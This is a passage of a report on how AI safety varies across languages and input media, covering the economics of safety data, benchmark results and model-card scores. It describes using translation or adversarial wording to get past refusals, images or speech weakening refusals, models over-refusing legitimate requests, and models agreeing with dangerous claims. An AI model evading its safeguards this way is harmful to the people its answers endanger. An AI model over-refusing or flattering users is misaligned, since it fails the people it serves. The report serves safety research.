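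The next table shows the net saving for four languages, assuming a million English examples, β and ρ both equal to 0.5, and local examples at $9 each. The net saving is the reduction in accident losses minus the price of the examples, before subtracting the fixed cost.

| Market relative to English | Examples wanted | Still missing after transfer | Net saving from buying them | Bought if F = $20,000 | Remaining risk relative to English |
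|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 22,300 | 21,300 | $1.3 million | 21,300 | 6.7 times |
| 1/1,000 | 4,800 | 3,800 | $69,000 | 3,800 | 14 times |
| 1/5,000 | 1,640 | 640 | $2,600 | 0 | 32 times |
| 1/15,000 | 790 | 0 | None | 0 | 32 times |

With transfer, the developer buys no safety data for any language with less than about 1/2,100 of the English market, a threshold more than 100 times higher than without transfer. Transfer cheaply provides most of the early safety gains in these languages, and the remaining gains aren't worth the fixed cost of collecting data.

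Transfer can leave a language's speakers worse off. Without it, the developer would have bought 1,640 examples for the language with 1/5,000 of the market, and its speakers would have faced about 25 times the English risk. With transfer, the developer buys none, and they face 32 times the English risk. Tsoy proves that when data has no fixed cost, extra data from the provider never reduces the total level of safety, because the agencies cut their own purchases by no more than the amount they gain.

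The value of *ρ* matters most here. With *ρ* at 0.3, a million English examples would be worth only 63 local ones, and at 0.7, nearly 16,000. Tsoy takes the form of the transfer term from a theoretical result, not from tests on languages, and measured transfer between languages varies by model.

### When neglect is efficient

Covering the language with 1/5,000 of the market would cost about $25,800, including the fixed cost, and would prevent about $8,400 in accident losses. The same money would prevent about three times as much in losses in English, where the developer has bought data until the last dollar spent prevents a dollar of losses. If those losses include all the harm that users suffer, buying no data in the smaller language is efficient, and a public body with the same budget and aim would also buy none.

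The developer probably doesn't bear all the harm. It loses money when customers leave, the press reports a failure or a regulator fines it, but a person may follow bad advice and fall ill without any of these happening. In this example, neglecting the language is inefficient if the developer bears less than about 42% of the total harm, because covering the language would then be worthwhile when all the harm is counted.

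Efficiency in this sense also measures harm in money, so harm to poorer people counts for less. Acemoglu and Linn define market size as roughly the number of users times what they are willing to pay, and cite Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on malaria because the people who suffer from it can't pay much. A language with 50 million poor speakers could be a smaller market than one with 5 million rich speakers. Someone who thinks a Hausa speaker's safety matters as much as a Finnish speaker's can reject the developer's choice even if the calculation behind it is correct.

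Users often can't judge safety when they choose a product. A Wolof speaker can tell quickly whether a chatbot writes good Wolof, but may never discover that its advice about a medicine was wrong. If two apps look equally good, the developer of the safer one can't charge more for it. Tsoy's model simplifies this by assuming that consumers respond to price and not to safety, and that the agencies care about accidents only because of reputation and penalties. Even those pressures may be weak in a language that few journalists or regulators test, which would make *b* smaller as well as *A*.

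Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds up profits and consumers' gains from the products, but omits direct harm to consumers. When Tsoy includes that harm in an appendix, the best amount of safety data can rise or fall. It rises if data can prevent most of the harm. It can fall if many accidents are unavoidable, because a safer product is cheaper to run and sells more, and higher sales can lead to more accidents.

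### Who gets the benefit

Even when someone is willing to pay for safety, the money may not reach the company that could provide it most cheaply. In Tsoy's model, the provider's data helps every agency, but the provider collects only part of the benefit, through fees it negotiates with each of them. Suppose it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power. At ρ = 0.5, as long as the agencies are also buying data, it buys a quarter as many examples as would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to buy more examples, but they bargain separately.

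In that case the agencies make up the shortfall, so the industry wastes money but users are no less safe. In a small language the agencies might not make it up, because one that serves a few hundred Wolof speakers is unlikely to pay a fixed cost that the provider itself finds too high. Users are then less safe. The provider also has much less reason to buy data for a language that few companies serve. In the same example, it buys four times as much data if the number of clients doubles.

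Competition between the agencies partly offsets this. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so each buys more data than would suit them as a group. With two agencies, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, each aims for 21% more than the amount that maximises industry profit, but 17% less than the amount that is best once consumers' gains count too. At that value of γ, Tsoy's formulas imply that competition pushes data purchases above the latter amount only when there are at least eight agencies. A small language probably has fewer than eight serious competitors, so they would buy too little data.

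The economist Michael Spence's 1975 work on product quality gives another reason for a mismatch, which applies even if users can judge safety perfectly. Spence argued that a monopolist can't learn from prices how much its more committed customers value quality. A company deciding whether to improve a product looks at how much more it could charge without losing buyers, and that depends on the marginal buyers, who are close to leaving. As Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Monopoly*, explain, the monopolist raises quality until the extra cost per unit equals the benefit to the marginal buyer, while a planner would use the average benefit to all buyers.

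Suppose better safety in Javanese would cost $2 per user each year. Many Javanese speakers also use Indonesian and would switch languages or apps easily. They might value the improvement at $1. Older people who rely on Javanese might value it at $5, and the average across all users could be $4. The developer can raise its price by only $1 without losing the users who would switch, so it may turn down an improvement that is worth twice its cost.

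The developer may instead provide more safety than the average user would pay for if the buyers closest to leaving are hospitals that insist on careful answers. A monopolist also tends to sell to fewer people, mainly those who value the product most, and Ellison notes that this often pushes quality the other way. Sibly (2007) reports in *Examining Skewed Quality* that Spence called his own results "somewhat discouraging" because they don't settle whether quality will be too low or too high.

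Later work on platforms leaves the same uncertainty. Weyl, in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, extended Spence's argument to products whose users benefit from one another. Javanese speakers could benefit in this way if one person's complaint about a bad answer led to better answers for others. A profit-maximising platform counts such benefits only when they go to marginal users. Tan and Wright (2018), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, corrected Weyl's formulas and showed that they describe the incentive to change a price slightly, not how far the final price is from the best one.

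Charging each group of users separately would reduce the problem, but Veiga, Weyl and White point out in *Multidimensional Platform Design* that many platforms can't do that. A chat subscription usually covers every language at one price, so users who badly want safer answers in Javanese can't pay extra for them.

A company that sells several versions of a product has a further reason to hold down the quality of the cheaper ones, because a good cheap version tempts customers away from the expensive one. Sibly summarises the standard result, in which customers who value quality least get less of it than is efficient, while those who value it most get the efficient amount. This reasoning applies better to free and paid versions of a model than to languages. English speakers won't switch to Wolof to save on a subscription, so a developer gains nothing by making its Wolof service worse on purpose.

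### Misuse through translation

All these calculations assume that weak protection in a language harms only its speakers, but misuse can also harm people who don't speak it. A person who gets a refusal in English could use a translation tool to ask in a language where the model is less careful. So a developer that wants to prevent misuse in English has a reason to protect other languages too, and that reason is just as strong for languages with few speakers.

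In the language with 1/5,000 of the market, accidents cost the developer about $38,000 if it relies on transfer from English. If misuse by outsiders through that language would cost the developer another $500,000, local data that prevented most of the misuse would easily be worth its $25,800 price.

The argument weakens when many languages are unprotected. If 50 languages are equally unprotected, covering 49 of them achieves little, because people can use the last one. Covering all 50 would cost about $1.3 million, which is more than the $500,000 at stake. Outsiders may also gain the least from using the smallest languages, because when a model performs poorly in a language, its harmful answers will often be poor and will lose more in translation. This limit should matter less as models improve.

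Where the threat of misuse is serious, a developer has cheaper options than buying local data for each language. It can translate requests into English and screen them with an English guard model, or make the model refuse anything that looks risky in a language it handles badly. Either might stop a request for help with a weapon, whoever sent it.

Neither an English guard model nor more refusals in Wolof does much for a mother who asks in Wolof how much fever medicine she can give her child. Her question isn't harmful, so the guard model should let it through, and the main model may then give her the wrong dose. English speakers have no reason to seek out worse medical advice in Wolof, so the harm stays with Wolof speakers, and the developer has little stake in preventing it because they are a small market. If the developer tells the model to refuse more in Wolof, the mother may get no answer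 at all. The same may happen to a woman who wants to know whether her ex-husband is reading her email.

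## How safe models are in different languages

Early tests found very large gaps in safety between languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to under 1% of harmful requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages. The 79% includes every request that drew a harmful answer in at least one of the several low-resource languages they tried. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) found that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to ordinary requests more often as a language's resources shrank. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of requests in English and 35% in low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues attribute these last figures to GPT-5, which Shen and colleagues did not test.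 Developers have since replaced all of the tested models several times.

### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

Results for newer models are more mixed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from five companies on 315 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Many were smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most models were tested at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million answers.

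GPT-5.2 graded the answers. A refusal counted as safe even if it came with some general information, while an answer with any usable detail counted as unsafe. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of 300 answers. One agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them and the other on 97%.

An unsafe response rate can't show why a model failed, so Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. A pupil who gets a translated maths question wrong may be weak at maths, but the question may also be harder in that language, or the translator may have garbled it. The method estimates each of these effects separately. Applied to safety, the formula is

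P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Some of these letters meant something else in the economic model. Here *θ* (theta) is the model's general level of safety, and *δ* (delta) is how much safer or less safe the model is in the given language. *β* is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, *γ* is how much harder the language makes every request for every model, and *τ* (tau) is any difficulty specific to that request in that language. *α* (alpha) is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability, as in the formula for comparing two reward-model scores.

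In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so if α = 1, θ = 3 and β = 1, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. If δ = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7 in Javanese, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. A plain count of safe answers would show only the fall, but the method can separate its causes because δ affects one model on all requests, γ affects all models on all requests, and τ affects all models on one request. To separate γ from τ, the researchers picked 40 requests whose difficulty seemed to change little between languages and held τ close to zero for those. Individual values of τ are therefore less certain than the ranking of models.

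The highest values of τ came from a request about hot-wiring a car. The Bengali translation turned it into a question about warming up a car, and 57% of the answers counted as unsafe. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations produced some extreme cases but did not explain the overall pattern.

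English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations. This is the most surprising result, and it also appears in the raw rates.

| Developer's models | Configurations | Unsafe response rate, all languages | English least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

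Twenty of the 22 come from five models, four versions of Grok and one DeepSeek model, so the result rests on fewer models than the count implies. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older studies. DeepSeek's model gave so few unsafe answers in any language that its reversal is probably small, but Grok's is larger. Across all Grok configurations, the unsafe response rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from versions that answer without reasoning first, whose unsafe response rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions had rates of 10.0% and 6.8%.

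Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with XSafety, the dataset with proofread machine translations. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before. The language in which a model is least safe can evidently change with the set of requests.

A model can also look safe in a language because it doesn't understand the question. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini mark any of Grok's answers in English and the three low-resource languages that showed a failure to understand, such as a request for a translation or a reply in an unrelated language. It marked about 4% of the Javanese answers and fewer in the others. Leaving those out raised the Javanese unsafe response rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still about six points below English. The researchers also read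 300 pairs of requests and answers from configurations with the reversal, and found that the English answers gave detailed help while those in the low-resource languages were short refusals. The check would miss a model that half understood a request, noticed an alarming word and refused, so poor comprehension may still explain some of the refusals.

In low-resource languages, models were more likely to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another. Testing each request only once is therefore least reliable in these languages.

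### Why other tests find larger gaps

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages and found that safety in English does not reliably carry over to the other languages. On requests that the models had handled safely in English, average failure rates in the other languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Part of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues comes from that last condition. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 22 of 100 requests in English and 12 in another language, with six requests in both groups. Of the 78 requests it handled safely in English, it fails six in the other language. The metric gives 7.7%, which looks like a loss of safety, although the model is safer in the other language. Such a metric can't show a reversal like Grok's. Chance also raises the figure, because a model that refused a request once in English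 might have answered it on a second try. Migone also calculated the rates in three ways that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

The choice of languages also matters. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are widely spoken, but a list of 78 low-resource languages must include many much smaller ones. Migone found the failures concentrated in certain language families. This pattern is hard to separate from translation quality, because the translations broke down in some languages, but differences between models remained after every control.

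The models may be older than the October 2026 date suggests, because Welo Data (2025) announced what is probably the same study in November 2025, covering ten models and 79 languages. Welo Data supplies multilingual training data, so it gains if developers believe the gap is large.

Among open models, the direction of the gap depends heavily on the model. Neuwinger and colleagues translated 200 harmful English requests into up to 59 other languages. They also made localised versions, which replace a general term with a local example, such as a particular extremist group.

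| Model | English | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |

Testing only in English would have found no unsafe answers from Olmo and would have made Llama look less safe than it is in most other languages. Gemma's result depends on the requests. On a second set of 500, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation.

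The wording of requests can also reverse the safety gap between languages. Across six models and ten languages, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that high-resource languages tended to be safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to adversarial wording, which is designed to defeat a model's safeguards. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) found that such wording raised GPT-4's unsafe response rate in English from about 1% to 28%. Rates were higher in other languages, but they no longer depended much on how well resourced the language was. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarially worded requests about weapons, terrorism and crime in English and Korean, and the models generally gave less harmful answers in Korean. Without the adversarial wording, the difference became small for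 closed models and reversed for open ones.

Two tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, disagree on whether it is less safe in Yoruba than in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), it gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests and between five and eight to the same requests in Yoruba. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), its unsafe response rate was 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, which the paper attributes to poor comprehension. Another model in that study, Aya 101, looked 35 points safer in Yoruba but had a comprehension score of only 28%. GPT-4o mini was less safe in Yoruba, with an unsafe response rate of 41%, compared with 18% in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar results in both languages.

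AI graders are a further source of error. Zhang and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2's grades agreed with people's using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa averaged 0.96 in English but about 0.73 in Chinese, Bengali and Javanese, though with only 30 answers per language. In the joint tests by government institutes, AI graders' verdicts differed most from human experts' in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Grading can therefore be unreliable even in a language with plenty of text online, such as Japanese.

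### What developers test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reports that safety training rarely takes place outside English and, where it does, covers only a handful of high-resource languages. The Forum also considers it unclear whether failures in other languages come from the models, the filters around them, or both. Finding out requires testing the model alone as well as the finished product.

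Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Through the developer interface, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, the model gave harmful answers to 3.7% of these requests. With the instructions that Anthropic adds in its chat app, it did so for 1.5%. The rates of over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests, were 0.09% and 0.47% respectively.

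These figures combine all seven languages, so they don't show whether the model is equally safe in each. If every language had the same number of requests, an average rate of 3.7% could come from 3.0% in six languages and 7.6% in the seventh.

None of the seven languages is low-resource. Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual and says it typically replies in the user's language, with quality that varies by language. The same system card reports general-knowledge tests in 42 and 44 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but Anthropic's published safety results don't cover how Claude handles dangerous requests in those three languages.

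*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports safety scores for English alone and for all four tested languages combined, with 670 requests in each language. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 in English and overall, so neither showed a gap between languages on these requests. Harder requests might reveal one, since Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 2.5% of cases.

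The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average across all four languages than in English. Because the overall score includes English, the average for the other three languages must be about 0.04 below the English score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three. DeepSeek's two models scored slightly worse in English.

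### Local harms and translated tests

Most of these tests use requests translated from English. Translation makes languages easy to compare, but it carries over American concerns, such as social security numbers, and leaves out dangers that English speakers did not think to ask about. Native speakers examined 30 accurately translated requests from Zhang and colleagues' set that had extreme values of τ. They found that 12 contained a concept foreign to the culture or sounded more or less threatening than the original.

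The same answer can also be more dangerous in one country than another. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that in a country with few controls on access to biological materials, information that would be low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. Translating a test and its marking scheme would not account for this difference.

Neuwinger and colleagues' localised requests produced fewer unsafe answers than plain translations in most of the leading models, including five of seven on the smaller test set. But the two versions often exposed different failures. When the wording was otherwise identical, only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviours that either version drew out appeared with both. A developer that fixed every failure in the translated test would therefore still miss those that appear only with localised requests.

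Lee and colleagues separated language from setting more carefully. Professional translators and experts in adversarial testing prepared 670 tasks in four versions, combining English or Korean wording with an American or South Korean setting. Each task had a checklist for scoring the harmful details in an answer, with more serious details weighted up to three times as heavily. Korean wording tended to make answers less harmful. In some models, moving the scenario to South Korea cancelled part of that benefit, so a test that only translated American scenarios would have made those models look safer for Korean users than they were. Lee and colleagues also cite CAGE, a test in which adapting requests to Korean culture produced more harmful answers than translating them did. CAGE used AI-written requests about a wider range of harms, which may explain the difference.

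Some researchers start from the local language instead. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 short requests written in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. They include questions a troubled teenager might ask about exams, family or self-harm, as well as requests from people with bad intentions. The dataset uses only standard Albanian. Zaghouani and colleagues warn that people often express harmful ideas in slang or dialect, so the test may understate the risk. The dataset also has no matched, independently written English version, so it can't be used to measure a safety gap between the two languages.

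Singapore organised a broader search for local failures. The Frontier Model Forum reports that more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and succeeded more than 1,000 times. That total can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the participants were looking for failures, but the stereotypes they found show which groups and places English tests had overlooked.

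Extra caution about local subjects can lead a model to refuse legitimate requests. In a Korean test that Lee and colleagues describe, the Korean model HyperCLOVA X gave the fewest harmful answers to requests about Korean matters but also refused the most. A student who asks about a violent episode in the country's history may need the same names and places as someone who wants to glorify it. A model that learns to treat those names as warning signs will refuse to help the student. Neuwinger and colleagues' harmless requests could in principle be used to measure this problem, but their disputed labels make small differences between languages hard to interpret.

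### Agreement with dangerous claims

Refusal tests also miss sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users regardless of the facts. For example, a person may say that a dangerous mix of drugs is harmless, and the model may agree.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages. They wrote two replies to each statement, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated how probable the model considered each reply. For a reply of *N* tokens, the score is

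S = (1/N) × the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens

Dividing by *N* keeps longer replies from scoring lower just because of their length. A model counted as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher. This method removes the need to grade broken sentences in languages that a model writes badly.

All six models agreed more often in five languages that barely appear in ordinary training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than they did in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages. The increase was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on topics such as illegal activities and drug use. In these five languages, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics.

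The results were better in a middle group of 14 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M, whose developers had worked on some of these languages, agreed about as often in this group as in high-resource languages.

A choice between two fixed replies doesn't show what a model would write on its own. A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, so an increase towards 50% could reflect poor comprehension more than a tendency to agree. Rates above 70% are harder to explain that way, unless the agreeing replies were worded more predictably than the alternatives. The models are also small by current standards, with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

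A model that follows its safety rules may still give different advice in different languages. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude expresses different values depending on the language of the conversation. People in different places may reasonably want different advice about family or work, so this isn't necessarily a safety gap. It could become one if, for example, a model told a woman who described a controlling husband about her options in one language but advised her to be patient in another.

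### Large, middle-sized and small languages

For languages with a lot of text online, such as Chinese, French and Italian, the gap with English on harmful requests is now usually small, and some models are less safe in English. The average difference of about four points in *AIR-BENCH Live* is a reasonable guide for models that still make mistakes on such requests. Individual models can have much larger gaps, as Olmo and Grok do in opposite directions.

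Middle-sized languages such as Korean, Arabic, Thai and Hindi don't show a consistent gap either. The evidence is best for Korean, where the closed models that Lee and colleagues tested were slightly safer than in English, even on plain requests. Results for smaller models are less reassuring in Hindi. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least five unsafe answers to 75 requests in Hindi and none in English. With so few requests, the true failure rate in English could still be as high as about 4%.

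Large safety gaps that disadvantage speakers are most common in low-resource languages, but the gap doesn't necessarily widen steadily as resources decrease. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) sorted 18 languages into four groups by resource level and found a sharp change in safety between the second and third groups in every model tested.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the language. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 10.7% in both Swahili and Bengali, while GPT-4o mini's was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports a much wider spread for an older open model, Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a language of Russia) and 92% in Tajik. Some of those answers may have been too low in quality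 to be useful.

The strongest models of late 2026 write far better in small languages than Qwen2.5-14B does. Better writing could help them recognise a harmful request in Tajik, but it would also make any harmful answer more useful. The safety results published by the models' developers don't yet show which effect is larger.

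## Safety outside text chat: images, speech, video and agents

Nearly all safety tests that compare languages use typed requests, but people also send models photographs and voice messages, and companies build models into products that act on a user's behalf. A model that refuses a typed request may not refuse the same request in another form, partly because of how developers connect pictures and sound to a language model.

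### How a language model takes in pictures and sound

A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all its computation on these vectors. To let it accept pictures, developers usually add an encoder, a separate network that turns pictures into vectors. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is typical. It resizes each picture to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 squares, and the encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each square. A small connecting network converts these into vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the picture vectors and the user's typed question as one sequence.

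Sound can enter the same way, through an encoder that processes short slices of a recording. Some voice products instead transcribe the speech and pass only the transcript to the language model. If the transcript is accurate, safety training on text should then work about as well as it does for typed messages, but the transcript leaves out any sign in the voice that the speaker is a small child. A few newer models have no separate encoder. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4 12B, an open model from 2026, as "encoder-free".

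Developers often start with a language model already safety-trained on text. They train a network that connects images to the language model, using captioned pictures, and then train the model on questions and answers about pictures. Captions teach the network that a photograph of a knife should have roughly the same effect as the word "knife", but they don't teach the model which pictures should lead to a refusal.

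A simplified calculation shows how a refusal can fail even when the model understands the picture. Suppose the model refuses whenever a score, w·h, is above 1. The vector *h* represents the request inside the model, and *w* picks out the features of *h* that signal harm. If the same request arrives as a picture, its vector is *h* + *d*, where *d* is the difference that the medium makes. The score becomes

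w·(h + d) = w·h + w·d

If the typed request scores 1.4 and w·d is −0.6, the picture scores 0.8 and the model answers. If w·d were +0.6 instead, a harmless question that scores 0.7 in text would score 1.3 as a picture, and the model would refuse it. Training examples in the new medium correct both errors directly by showing the model which picture vectors should count as harmful.

Text and an image can be harmful together even when neither is harmful alone. The man who wants to read his ex-wife's email might upload a screenshot of a sign-in page that shows her address and ask for help getting in. Anyone who has forgotten a password could write the same sentence, and the screenshot is ordinary. To refuse, the model has to detect that the account isn't his.

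### The same request in different media

The cleanest way to measure a safety gap between media is to give a model the same request in each. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) does this with 24 versions of a 972-item test set, using different combinations of text, images, video and sound. MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model, refused a plain-text request for content that degrades people of a particular gender. When an image carried part of the request, the model began a list but moved on to warnings about the effects on society. With speech added, it gave detailed harmful steps.

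That example is one request to one model, but the overall results show the same pattern. Safety fell as the inputs became more complex, especially when they combined sound and pictures. Only three of the ten models scored above 0.6 out of 1 for both safety and consistency across media, and some scored as low as 0.14 on particular combinations.

As in low-resource languages, poor comprehension can make a model look safe, so *Omni-SafetyBench* calculates its rates only from the inputs that a model understood. If a model understands 40 of 100 spoken requests and gives harmful answers to 10, and understands all 100 typed requests and gives harmful answers to 15, speech looks safer on the raw rates, at 10% against 15% for text. Among the requests the model understood, the rate is 25% for speech and still 15% for text. As models get better at recognising speech, the 25% figure becomes the better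 guide to their behaviour.

*OutSafe-Bench* (2025) found a similar order. The models it tested were generally safest with text, less safe with audio and least safe with video. But it doesn't use the same requests in every medium, so its videos may be harder than its text prompts. Its averages also favor models that accept fewer kinds of input. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average risk score, 0.74, but that average covers only the media it supports. The best model that accepted all four media, a version of Qwen 2.5, scored 0.92.

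The benchmark has more than 18,000 text prompts but only 450 videos and 450 audio clips. This difference would make sense if video takes longer to collect and label. Having so few videos also makes the video results less certain than the text results.

Not every test finds that pictures weaken safety. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 26 expert testers wrote 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, half in text alone and half with pictures. Across four models, the text-only prompts were slightly more successful. The rate of harmful answers varied far more between models than between media, from about 10% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to about 62% for Pixtral 12B. Skilled testers probably look for whatever works in each medium, so this result may understate a gap that would appear with plain requests. Adversarial wording also shrank or reversed some of the gaps between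 languages.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these three tests, so the exact figures are out of date. The tests are more useful for showing which problems text data is unlikely to solve.

One such problem is that a request can be safe in some surroundings and dangerous in others. *SafeRI* (2026), a paper on making image models safer, describes a test called MSSBench with 1,960 request-image pairs. The image makes the request safe in half the pairs and unsafe in the other half. The test covers both chat and physical tasks, such as those a household robot might do. "Turn on the stove" is a safe request if there is a pan of soup on it, but not if there is a towel. Because the words are identical in both cases, text examples alone can't teach a model to tell them apart.

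*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests models that make video with sound from a mixture of inputs. It sorts harmful requests by whether all, some or none of the inputs are harmful on their own. A guard model that checks the text and the image separately could catch the first two kinds but would let the third through. The test also starts from harmless counterparts of the harmful requests, which developers can use to check that a stricter filter doesn't block ordinary videos.

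### Google's scores for text, languages and images

Google DeepMind is unusual in publishing separate safety scores for text, multilingual text and images. The scores appear in its model cards, short public documents that describe how the company built and tested each model. They show only how much the failure rate changed from an earlier model, not the rate itself.

The largest change is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026), where the new model improved on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 21.7 percentage points on images, compared with 1.84 on multilingual text and 1.18 on text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) describes these scores as changes in the violation rate, which is how often a model's answers break Google's safety policies. If the 2026 card uses the same measure, the older model must have broken the policies in at least 21.7% of the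 image tests, because a rate can't fall below zero.

The published figures don't establish that the older model was far less safe with images than with text, because the figures for text are also only minimums. The invented rates below show two situations that would produce the same published changes.

| | Text, old model | Text, new model | Images, old model | Images, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
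| Large gap in the old model | 10.0% | 8.8% | 22.0% | 0.3% |
| No gap in the old model | 25.0% | 23.8% | 25.0% | 3.3% |

In the second case, the older model was equally unsafe with text and images, and Google fixed only the image problem. A later model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), narrows the possibilities a little. It reports that text violations fell another 8.14 points from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so that model's rate was at least 8.14%. If the test had stayed the same, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have been at least 9.3%, which is much closer to the minimum for images than the earlier text minimum of 1.18%.

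The scores also call for caution because Google doesn't report whether its text and image tests contain matching requests. Automated graders produce the scores, and when Google's staff reviewed flagged answers, they judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". The older model had improved on its own predecessor's image score by 0.4 points without reasoning and 5.6 with it, while its text score got worse. Part of the later drop could therefore come from harder questions in the new image test.

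Even so, an improvement of 21.7 points is too large to dismiss. Needless refusals fell by 14.41 points in the same release, which suggests that the new model got better at recognising harm instead of just refusing more often. In its successor, text violations fell by 8.14 points but needless refusals rose by 5.32. Google attributes the rise to more refusals on sensitive topics.

The company's larger Flash models provide a longer series. The first two rows of the table come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (both 2025), and the rest come from its 2026 cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. All figures are in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer violations.

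| Model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 |

Images had the largest increase in violations when Google released 2.5 Flash, while it was training its models to refuse less and follow instructions more closely. The image score then showed no change in any of the last four rows, or in the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while the other two scores went up and down.

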